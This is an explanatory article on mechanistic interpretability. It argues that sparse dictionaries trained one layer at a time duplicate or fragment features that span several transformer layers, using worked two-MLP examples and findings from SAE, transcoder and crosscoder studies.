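# Features that span layers and the case against training sparse dictionaries one layer at a time

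## The residual stream, superposition and dictionaries trained on one layer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, using their internal activations and weights as well as their behavior. Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it produces activations, which are long vectors of numbers whose individual entries rarely mean anything to a human. Researchers therefore try to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few interpretable parts from a large learned list, called a sparse dictionary. They usually train a separate dictionary for every layer. Critics argue that many of the properties a model represents span several layers, and that separate dictionaries duplicate these properties or split them into pieces.

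### One running vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. In small models this vector has a few hundred entries, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. An attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, then works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

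$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Both steps add something to the old vector and neither replaces it. Unrolling the update back to the first layer gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. After any layer, then, the running vector is the initial vector plus everything the attention sublayers and MLPs have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream.

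An MLP reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its neuron activations by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Suppose the MLP at layer 3 has activations $m$ and writes $W^{3}_{\text{out}}m$. The MLP at layer 20 reads the stream $h$ by computing $W^{20}_{\text{in}}h$. Since $h$ is a sum that includes what layer 3 wrote, one term of this product is $W^{20}_{\text{in}}W^{3}_{\text{out}}m$. The matrix $W^{20}_{\text{in}}W^{3}_{\text{out}}$ is a fixed connection from layer 3 to layer 20, and Elhage and colleagues call such connections virtual weights. Layers 4 to 19 don't have to do anything to maintain it, because what layer 3 wrote stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. Some MLP neurons may do this, since their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as we would expect if they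 erased what they read.

The equations above leave out the normalization that real transformers apply to the stream before each read. For a given input, normalization is close to a linear map, which the neighboring weights can absorb, followed by division by a single number, so the argument about virtual weights still holds. But a contribution of fixed size has less effect as the rest of the stream grows.

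### More features than dimensions

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Anyone could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

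in which each direction $\phi_i$ stands for one feature and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the current token. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents or computes, whether or not any tool has found it. "This text is in French" and "this token ends a quotation" are the sort of thing people have in mind. There are known exceptions to the hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

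If every feature needed a perpendicular direction, a model could hold no more features than the stream has dimensions. Holding more than that is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses five feature strengths $x$ into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then estimates the original five as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were always active, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it kept more than two, along directions that were no longer all perpendicular.

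Suppose the five directions are unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and −0.81 for each of the other two. The readings of 0.31 are interference, since they make inactive features look slightly active. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes them and leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, has a reading of 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 remains in the output. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together, which is why superposition requires sparsity (each feature being inactive on most inputs).

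Something like superposition seems useful in transformers. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLPs below have 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results. But superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity), and Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

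### The sparse autoencoder

If a model's activations are sparse sums of many directions, a second, much simpler network might recover those directions from examples. This is the idea of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $h$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

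The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often many thousands of entries. Each entry is a latent, one unit of the trained dictionary, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

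The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This sum stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Designers typically also fix the length of every decoder column at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns, with no gain in sparsity. Newer variants enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

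Latents and features are easy to confuse, partly because many papers call both "features". Latents are whatever the training loss produced. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting point, often share fewer than half of their latents. Sparsity can also distort an otherwise sensible latent through absorption. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on the token "short" because a separate latent for that word already includes part of its direction, so one fewer latent needs to be active.

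A readable description also does not settle whether a latent is a feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that automated scores for how well a latent can be described fail to separate trained models from random ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) argues more generally that without ground truth, nobody can verify whether a latent is a genuine feature or a by-product of reconstruction.

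### The per-layer transcoder

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input vector, so its latents describe what the vector contains but not how those contents were computed. This is a serious limitation for studying an MLP. An SAE latent computed before the MLP is connected to one computed after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection varies with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this latent activates some later latent, but it wouldn't show whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames would too.

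Their remedy is the per-layer transcoder (PLT). It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE and a different target. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and has to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Now each latent is a small step of computation. Its encoder vector describes what it responds to in the stream, and its decoder vector describes what it then adds. Because the stream is linear, the direct effect of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ on latent $i'$ at a later layer $\ell'$ splits into two factors:

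$$z^{(\ell,i)} \times \big(f^{(\ell,i)}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{(\ell',i')}_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The first factor is the earlier latent's activation on this token. The second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. This is the virtual-weights argument applied to latents instead of whole layers.

To test how much this reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents at random from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and tried to work out what they responded to without looking at any text that activated them. In one case, the contributions came from latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the chosen latent responded to semicolons inside citations such as "(Smith, 1969; Jones, 1984)", and the text that activated it confirmed the guess.

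This does not appear to make transcoders worse than SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the same researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. At equal sparsity, transcoders performed as well as or better than SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers stop training SAEs on MLP outputs.

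A transcoder learns to match the MLP's outputs, but it could compute them through different intermediate steps than the MLP does. It also leaves out attention. The method of Dunefsky and colleagues takes the attention pattern on each input as given, without explaining it.

A per-layer dictionary is an SAE or transcoder that covers one layer, independently of those for other layers. Alternatives include crosscoders, whose latents are shared by several layers, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents help predict the MLP outputs of many layers. Per-layer dictionaries are still standard. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, at every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes some multi-layer dictionaries, but offers cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, according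 to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

### How researchers score a dictionary

Reconstruction error is the first term of the loss, the squared distance between the target and the dictionary's output, averaged over tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so papers often report explained variance instead:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

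where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Error generally falls as L0 rises, so comparing two dictionaries means little unless they have the same L0 or the same error, or both measures are plotted. For a whole model, L0 can be counted per layer or summed across layers. When a feature with one latent in each of 18 per-layer dictionaries is active, it adds 1 to each layer's count and 18 to the total.

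A small error can still fall on something the model needs, so researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activations and measure how well it predicts the next token. The measure of prediction is cross entropy, and lower is better. Some papers report the plain increase. Others report the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the cross entropy of the intact model, $H^*$ the value with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the value with the activations set to zero. The percentage can flatter. If the intact model scores 3.0, zeroing the activations gives 8.0 and the reconstruction gives 3.2, the loss recovered is 96 percent, yet an increase of 0.2 can be a large step backwards for a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a sobering case in those terms. With a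 dictionary of 16 million latents inserted, OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Sparse probing tests whether a concept that humans have labeled in advance, such as the profession of the person in a text, can be detected from a few latents. The researcher picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a linear classifier on those alone, and reports its accuracy. At $k=1$, the accuracy shows how well a single latent tracks the concept.

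It is a noisy measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) rescored one unchanged SAE with five random seeds and calculated that two single-run scores at $k=1$ must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be meaningful. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers this threshold to 0.4 points, but variants of the same design are still hard to tell apart.

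A dictionary can score well on error and sparsity and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign a separate one to every activation vector. It would have an L0 of 1 and reconstruct perfectly, but explain nothing. Their benchmark includes a milder, real example. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine latents together, reconstruct slightly worse than their rivals but separate concepts considerably better. Experimenters can check latents against features directly only on synthetic data, where they choose the true directions.

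Each of these dictionaries is trained on the activations of a single layer. But the residual stream carries each layer's output to all later layers, and several layers can contribute to the same feature. This raises the question of what a dictionary trained on only one of those layers learns about such a feature.

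## Five patterns that look like one feature across several layers

A feature can appear at several layers for different reasons. One layer may compute it and leave it in the residual stream, where later layers may strengthen it or change its direction. Several layers may each compute part of it. What looks like one feature may also be two, with the model computing one from the other. Per-layer dictionaries fail differently in each case, and merging latents across layers helps in some cases but does harm in others.

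Two consecutive MLPs at a single token position are enough to show all of this. If $h_0$ is the stream before them, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what MLP 1 and MLP 2 add to it, then

$$h_1 = h_0 + u_1(h_0), \qquad h_2 = h_1 + u_2(h_1).$$

Let $\phi$ be a unit vector representing a feature, such as "this text is about Denmark". The examples don't involve attention, and normalization matters only for amplification.

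### Persistence and amplification

Persistence means that one layer computes a feature and the residual stream carries it unchanged from then on. For example, MLP 1 writes $1.0\,\phi$, MLP 2 writes nothing along $\phi$, and the stream contains $1.0\,\phi$ after each of them. The same direction appears in the stream at every later layer, at the same strength and on the same tokens, but it appears in only one MLP's output. So persistence produces duplicates in SAEs trained on the stream, but not in per-layer transcoders.

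The stream usually grows from layer to layer, while a persistent feature in it doesn't shrink. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the norm of the stream (its length as a vector) increases by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, to almost five times its starting value. The norm grows exponentially in many other models too, although it sometimes falls in models from the research group EleutherAI. The weights cause part of this growth. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights get larger at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and many of the later MLPs produce steadily larger outputs even on random inputs of a fixed size.

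This matters because each sublayer reads a copy of the stream that has been normalized to a standard size. Suppose a feature has strength 10 at layer 5, where the stream has norm 100. If no later layer changes it, it still has strength 10 at layer 41, but the stream's norm is now about 488. The feature has fallen from 10 percent of the norm to 2 percent, and a neuron that reads it receives about a fifth of the signal. To keep it at 10 percent, the layers in between would have to add about 39 in the same direction, increasing the feature's strength by 4.5 percent per layer.

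In amplification, later layers write a feature again so that it stays strong relative to a growing stream. A neuron can amplify a feature $\phi$ if its input and output weights both point along $\phi$. In the two-MLP example, MLP 1 writes $0.6\,\phi$, and MLP 2 reads this and adds two thirds of it, or $0.4\,\phi$. The stream therefore contains $0.6\,\phi$ after MLP 1 and $1.0\,\phi$ after MLP 2.

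It is less clear why the stream grows at all. One plausible explanation is that deleting old content is hard. A layer would have to write the exact negative of that content, but it reads the stream only after normalization, which removes the stream's true size. It is easier to write new content slightly larger than the old, so that the old content makes up a smaller share of the stream. The norm follows a different curve at the first token of a text, which is consistent with this explanation, because the activations there are the same in every text and a model could learn to cancel them accurately.

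*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what looks like amplification. The prompt is an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's counterpart blank. Per-layer transcoders represent part of the computation as a length-seven path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Anyone tracing the model's answer back to the prompt has to follow every latent, and the path breaks at any layer whose dictionary lacks its Copenhagen latent.

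### Direction drift

In direction drift, the model represents the same feature along different directions at different layers. Suppose MLP 1 writes $1.0\,\phi$. MLP 2 reads it and writes $-0.2\,\phi + 0.6\,\chi$, where $\chi$ is perpendicular to $\phi$. The stream now contains $0.8\,\phi + 0.6\,\chi$, which still has length 1 and appears on the same tokens but has turned by 37 degrees.

Whether this counts as one feature or two depends on how a researcher matches latents across layers. Matching them by the tokens on which they activate will reveal the connection, which matching by direction may miss. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) match by tokens in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and they also give some evidence on how drift comes about. They trained one dictionary to reconstruct both the stream before an MLP and that MLP's output. For latents with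 a substantial presence in both, the two directions were positively correlated on average, but only weakly and with a lot of variation. They infer that MLPs relay many features along a different axis without transforming them nonlinearly.

Matching features by the tokens they activate on can also mislead. If two distinct features are always active together, at proportional strengths, we can't tell them from one feature that has drifted across layers by looking at activations alone.

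### Two layers as parallel branches

The remaining way for one feature to span layers is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute it in parallel and each contributes a part. This sounds impossible at first, since MLP 2 runs after MLP 1 and takes its output as part of its input. But the input to MLP 2's neurons is

$$W^2_{\text{in}}h_1 = W^2_{\text{in}}h_0 + W^2_{\text{in}}u_1(h_0).$$

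If the last term is close to zero for the neurons that matter, they get practically the same input as if they sat in MLP 1. Then

$$h_2 \approx h_0 + u_1(h_0) + u_2(h_0),$$

and this is exactly what a single, wider MLP with both sets of neurons side by side would produce. Lindsey and colleagues therefore redraw two consecutive layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra edge through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. In their view, a model might well split a computation this way if it has more layers than the computation has steps.

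Suppose MLP 1 computes $0.6\,\phi$ from the tokens and MLP 2 independently computes $0.4\,\phi$ from the same tokens. The stream then contains $0.6\,\phi$ and later $1.0\,\phi$, and the MLP outputs contain $0.6\,\phi$ and $0.4\,\phi$, exactly as in the amplification example. No amount of activation data could distinguish the two cases. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with their results. Many of their latents gain strength gradually over several layers, which would fit either cross-layer superposition or a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies. Almost two years later, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates persistence from joint formation but still reports both explanations for the gradual strengthening.

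*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the term "cross-layer superposition" differently, to mean that a few sparse features at multiple layers are active at the same time and encode a single concept. This definition describes what a dictionary would find rather than what the layers do, and a persistent or amplified feature could also satisfy it.

One example is a small artificial network that computes the AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no inputs, of which only a few are active at once. The task comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 100 inputs would take 4,950 neurons, and the number grows with the square of $m$.

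Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons when $m$ is large. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two inputs in its subset are active. No single neuron computes "A and B", but the average over all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B approximates it, because other active inputs seldom fall into the same subsets. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the error takes about four times as many neurons. In a real model, later layers would take this average when they read the result. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of the same task, uses a trainable readout layer in place of those later layers.

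So far, all of these neurons sit in one MLP. We can spread them across layers by reserving one part of the residual stream for the inputs and a perpendicular part for the ANDs, and assigning each neuron to a randomly chosen MLP. Since no MLP reads from the part of the stream where the others write, every neuron computes exactly what it would have computed in one large MLP. The network still computes every AND to within the same error, but no single layer computes "A and B" by itself.

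Suppose ten neurons have both A and B in their subsets, and each writes 0.1 along the direction for "A and B". Three are in the first MLP and seven are in later ones. When A and B are the only active inputs, the stream's component along this direction is 0.3 after the first MLP and 1.0 after the last.

If one of the three early neurons also has C in its subset, it will write 0.1 along the direction for "A and C", even though C is inactive. Provided no other neuron has all three inputs in its subset, this false signal is a third as strong as the true one after the first MLP and a tenth as strong at the end. An SAE trained on the stream near the start would have to learn from these partial sums.

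This network is hand-built, so it shows only that cross-layer superposition is possible. But trained models may not need an elaborate arrangement to produce it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already contains all the pairwise ANDs in linearly readable form. Their proof covers a single MLP, and there is little theory for many layers. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a model can hold distributed across layers.

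### Multi-step circuits

In a multi-step circuit, a later layer transforms an intermediate result from an earlier layer. Let $\psi$ stand for "this token is Copenhagen". MLP 1 writes $1.0\,\psi$, and MLP 2 reads this and writes $1.0\,\phi$, the feature for Denmark. A hand-built network that computes two XORs in one layer and their AND in the next has the same structure.

Here the activations contain $\psi$ after MLP 1 and both $\psi$ and $\phi$ after MLP 2. The two are easy to separate on a varied set of texts, because Denmark also comes up in texts that mention only Aarhus. If every text about Denmark named Copenhagen, $\psi$ and $\phi$ would be active together, and they would look like a single feature whose direction changes between layers.

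The difference matters if you want one latent per feature. Merging the 0.6 and the 0.4 from the cross-layer example into a single latent loses nothing important, because the two MLPs were doing the same step, but merging $\psi$ with $\phi$ would erase a step in the model's computation.

### Where fragments appear

When two MLPs write $0.6\,\phi$ and $0.4\,\phi$, a dictionary trained on either MLP's output can learn at most a fragment of the feature. It may not learn even that. Consider the standard SAE loss when a fragment of strength $\alpha$ is the only thing present. A latent with activation $z$ and a decoder column along $\phi$ costs

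$$(\alpha - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

and the cheapest choice is $z = \alpha - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, the fragment of 0.6 gets an activation of 0.1. The fragment of 0.4 gets none at all, so the dictionary for MLP 2 would leave it in the reconstruction error. The complete feature, at strength 1.0, would get 0.5. In practice researchers rescale activations and tune $\lambda$ for each site, so these thresholds shift, but a feature split into weak parts is still harder to detect than the same feature in one piece.

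An SAE trained on the residual stream after MLP 2 doesn't have this problem, because its input already contains the sum of the parts, $1.0\,\phi$, with no trace of the split. An SAE trained on the stream between the two MLPs would find $0.6\,\phi$, the same direction at lower strength.

Whether a dictionary fragments a feature depends on where researchers train it. Per-layer transcoders and SAEs on MLP outputs learn the fragments. SAEs on the residual stream learn the whole feature after the last contributing layer has written to it, and they learn it again at each later layer where it persists. The complaint that per-layer dictionaries fragment features therefore applies mostly to dictionaries for MLP outputs, and the complaint that they duplicate features applies mostly to those for the residual stream.

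### Two tests

Activations alone can't distinguish all the patterns, so researchers have to look at how the layers interact. One test is to check whether the earlier layer's result lies in a different subspace from the later layer's. If MLP 1 and MLP 2 both write along $\phi$, they are adding to the same feature. If MLP 1 writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to $\phi$, it may be computing an intermediate result in a multi-step circuit. Drift can also change a feature's direction a lot, however, so researchers should check whether the two directions are active on the same inputs. A text about Aarhus would activate a Denmark feature but not a Copenhagen feature, whereas the two directions of a drifted feature would be active on the same texts.

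The other test cuts the link between the layers. The researcher removes MLP 1's contribution from the input to MLP 2 and leaves it in the stream for everything else:

$$h_2^{\text{cut}} = h_1 + u_2(h_0 + \bar u_1).$$

Here $\bar u_1$ is MLP 1's average output over many inputs. Using the average instead of zero (mean ablation) keeps MLP 2's input closer to its usual inputs. The table gives the results for the running examples, assuming the feature is rare enough for its average to be negligible.

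| Pattern | MLP 1 writes | MLP 2 writes | Stream after both | Stream after both, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | $1.0\,\phi$ | nothing | $1.0\,\phi$ | $1.0\,\phi$ |
| Amplification | $0.6\,\phi$ | $0.4\,\phi$ | $1.0\,\phi$ | $0.6\,\phi$ |
| Direction drift | $1.0\,\phi$ | $-0.2\,\phi + 0.6\,\chi$ | $0.8\,\phi + 0.6\,\chi$ | $1.0\,\phi$ |
| Cross-layer superposition | $0.6\,\phi$ | $0.4\,\phi$ | $1.0\,\phi$ | $1.0\,\phi$ |
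| Multi-step circuit | $1.0\,\psi$ | $1.0\,\phi$ | $1.0\,\psi + 1.0\,\phi$ | $1.0\,\psi$ |

Amplification and cross-layer superposition now give different results, but neither test is enough alone. If MLP 1 wrote only $0.05\,\phi$ and MLP 2 amplified it to 1.0, cutting the link would remove 95 percent of the feature, which looks a lot like a multi-step circuit. The subspace test would show that MLP 1 had already written along $\phi$.

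### Layers that work in parallel and also feed each other

Real layers may not fit a single row of the table. Suppose MLP 2 computes 0.25 of its 0.4 directly from the tokens and gets the other 0.15 by amplifying what MLP 1 wrote. Cutting the link between them leaves $0.85\,\phi$, so it is fair to call the layers mostly parallel. But this division works only because the two contributions are additive. If the relevant neurons in MLP 2 activate only when they receive both the tokens and MLP 1's result, cutting either input removes the entire 0.4, and there is no definite answer to how much of it was parallel work.

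A team at Google DeepMind found a case of this kind in the language model Pythia 2.8B when they studied how it recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Layers 0 and 1 gather the parts of the athlete's name at its last token, and attention hardly matters for the lookup after that. MLPs 2 to 6 then turn the name into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. By layer 6, the classifier is right for about 90 percent of athletes. Its accuracy improves fairly smoothly from layer to layer, which is consistent with each of the five MLPs contributing to the lookup.

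Looking up a name requires something like an AND of the first and last names, since Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball but a Michael Duncan might not. The team's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons in all five MLPs compute such ANDs directly from the name and write facts about the athlete straight to the residual stream. If so, one large MLP could replace all five, which would make this a case of cross-layer superposition.

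The Google DeepMind team tested whether these MLPs work in parallel by mean-ablating the path between each pair. Performance dropped significantly, especially for the paths that start at MLP 2. The team considers this weak evidence against parallel work, because MLP 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname's contribution to the residual stream. If the later MLPs had adapted to the doubled input, cutting the path could still hurt performance. Preserved performance would have been good evidence for parallel branches, but a drop has several possible explanations.

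So the team also measured where the ANDs arise. For any signal in the model, they took its average value for the full name, subtracted the averages for names that share only the first name or only the surname, and added the average for names that share neither. The result is 1 for a perfect AND and 0 for anything that just sums the two parts. They compared this quantity before and after each neuron's nonlinearity to estimate how much of the AND that neuron had computed itself. ANDs that neurons computed and passed directly to the attention head that extracts the sport accounted for a median of only 23 percent of the total. Much of the rest must have passed through more than one MLP.

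This is better evidence against purely parallel work, and the team calls it strong. They also warn that the experiment is complicated and involved many subjective choices. The experiment also doesn't show that the other 77 percent comes from genuine intermediate steps, since a neuron that only amplifies an AND from an earlier layer would count toward the 77 percent too.

One neuron in layer 5 shows that the patterns can mix, because it both amplifies a feature and helps compute it. It activates more strongly on baseball players than on other athletes, and removing it from the model makes predictions about baseball players clearly worse. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it in part amplifies the direction it responds to. That direction and two others that promote "baseball" in the output were then removed from the neuron's input. A neuron that only amplified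 the feature should have dropped to about 50 percent, or chance, at separating baseball players from other athletes, but this one still scored 83 percent, compared with 88.7 before.

Multi-step circuits can also mix with amplification. In the analogy prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that a set of Copenhagen latents activates a Denmark latent, and that Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over further layers. Under the subspace test, the step from Copenhagen to Denmark would count as a multi-step circuit. Within each concept, the later latents look like amplification, except that part of the boost comes from the other concept. A dictionary that collapses the Copenhagen chain into one latent in an early layer makes the computation much easier to read but removes the exchange between the two concepts. Ameisen and colleagues note that this simplified version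 is mechanistically unfaithful if the model itself contains the exchange.

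## What single-layer tools reveal about features across layers

Researchers traced features across layers before they had dictionaries designed for the purpose. Some fitted one ordinary dictionary to vectors from every layer. Others trained a separate dictionary for each layer and then looked for matching latents. These methods can show that something recurs from layer to layer, but rarely why it does.

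### One dictionary for all of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted a single sparse dictionary to the residual stream of BERT, a 12-layer language model. They pooled the vectors from all layers, so any latent could be active at any layer. To see where a latent mattered most, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer.

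These averages change smoothly with depth. Latents for particular word meanings peak in the early layers and then decline slowly through the last layer. This decline is consistent with the features persisting. BERT rescales the residual stream after every sublayer, so a feature that later layers leave unchanged takes up a smaller share of the stream as they add new content.

Latents for phrases and sentence patterns build up gradually and peak later, which is harder to interpret. One such latent responds to parentheses and numbers at layers 4 and 6, then shifts to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Conversions make up none of its 200 strongest activations at layer 6, 64.5 percent at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. Because these conversions contain parentheses and numbers, the change looks more like a multi-step circuit than one feature growing stronger. If so, the shared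 dictionary has merged the features for parentheses and numbers with the feature for conversions into one latent.

A latent could have a smooth curve without staying active across many layers on any one token, because the 1,000 largest activations can come from different tokens at each layer.

### Active at many layers, but rarely on the same token

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* trained one SAE per model on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. The models were five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each SAE keeps only the 32 largest latents for each vector. On the three smallest Pythia models, it reconstructs the vectors about as well as separate SAEs for each layer.

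The team expected features to persist, meaning that a latent would switch on at some layer and stay on at all later layers for that token. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were indeed active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token.

To measure this, the team turned the activations of latent $j$ on token $t$ into a distribution over layers,

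$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(h_{t,\ell'})},$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $z_j$ is the latent's activation. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at one layer only, and grows as its activity spreads out. With all tokens pooled, the average variance for one latent was between 54 and 88 percent of the total variance over all latents. For one latent on one token, it was only about 1 to 10 percent of the pooled figure.

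We can translate these ratios into layers. In a 12-layer model whose activity is spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is 11.9. A latent equally active from layer 4 through layer 12 on a token would have a variance of 6.7 on that token. But even the highest ratios give an average variance of only about 1.05 (10 percent of 88 percent of 11.9), less than the 1.25 of a latent equally active at just four neighboring layers.

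So latents in this SAE don't simply switch on and stay on across layers, though the model's features may. Because only 32 latents can be active on each vector, a feature that keeps its strength as the stream grows may have its latent displaced by stronger ones. The feature would still be in the stream, but its latent would no longer be active. Persistence also seems easier to see in larger models, where the stream changes less between neighboring layers and latents are active at more layers when tokens are pooled.

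### Whether direction drift is to blame

Direction drift could also make a latent stop activating while the feature is still present. Each latent in this SAE has one fixed direction, so if the feature turns away from it, another latent may activate instead.

Drift alone doesn't explain the results very well, though. If a feature's direction changed across layers in the same way on every token, the latent that matches its direction at layer 5 would be active around layer 5 on all tokens, and its pooled variance would be small as well. But the pooled variance is large, so drift would have to differ between tokens, or the feature would have to arise at different layers on different tokens.

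If a feature's direction rotated slightly at each layer, the SAE might learn several latents with similar directions for it. To test this, the team compared the cosine similarities between decoder columns with those between random vectors and those between artificial noisy copies. The decoder columns were only slightly more similar to each other than random vectors were, and few pairs were as similar as the noisy copies. This is evidence against families of near-duplicates, but it does not rule out features that rotate by a large angle, because those would not produce near-duplicates.

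The other check tried to undo the drift with a tuned lens, a learned affine map that translates each layer's stream into the form it takes at the last layer. If drift had made latents seem less persistent than they were, they should have stayed active over more layers with the lens applied. The variance on single tokens rose relative to the pooled variance, but the pooled variance itself fell to between 37 and 41 percent of the total, and the overall pattern stayed much the same.

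Drift is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The tuned lens also corrects for drift imperfectly, because it is trained to reproduce the model's final next-token predictions, which doesn't require aligning features that matter for something else.

### Matching latents by when they are active

Another approach keeps a separate SAE for each layer and looks for corresponding latents across layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small by correlating latents' activations over 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by judging whether pairs of lat

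 descriptions meant the same thing.

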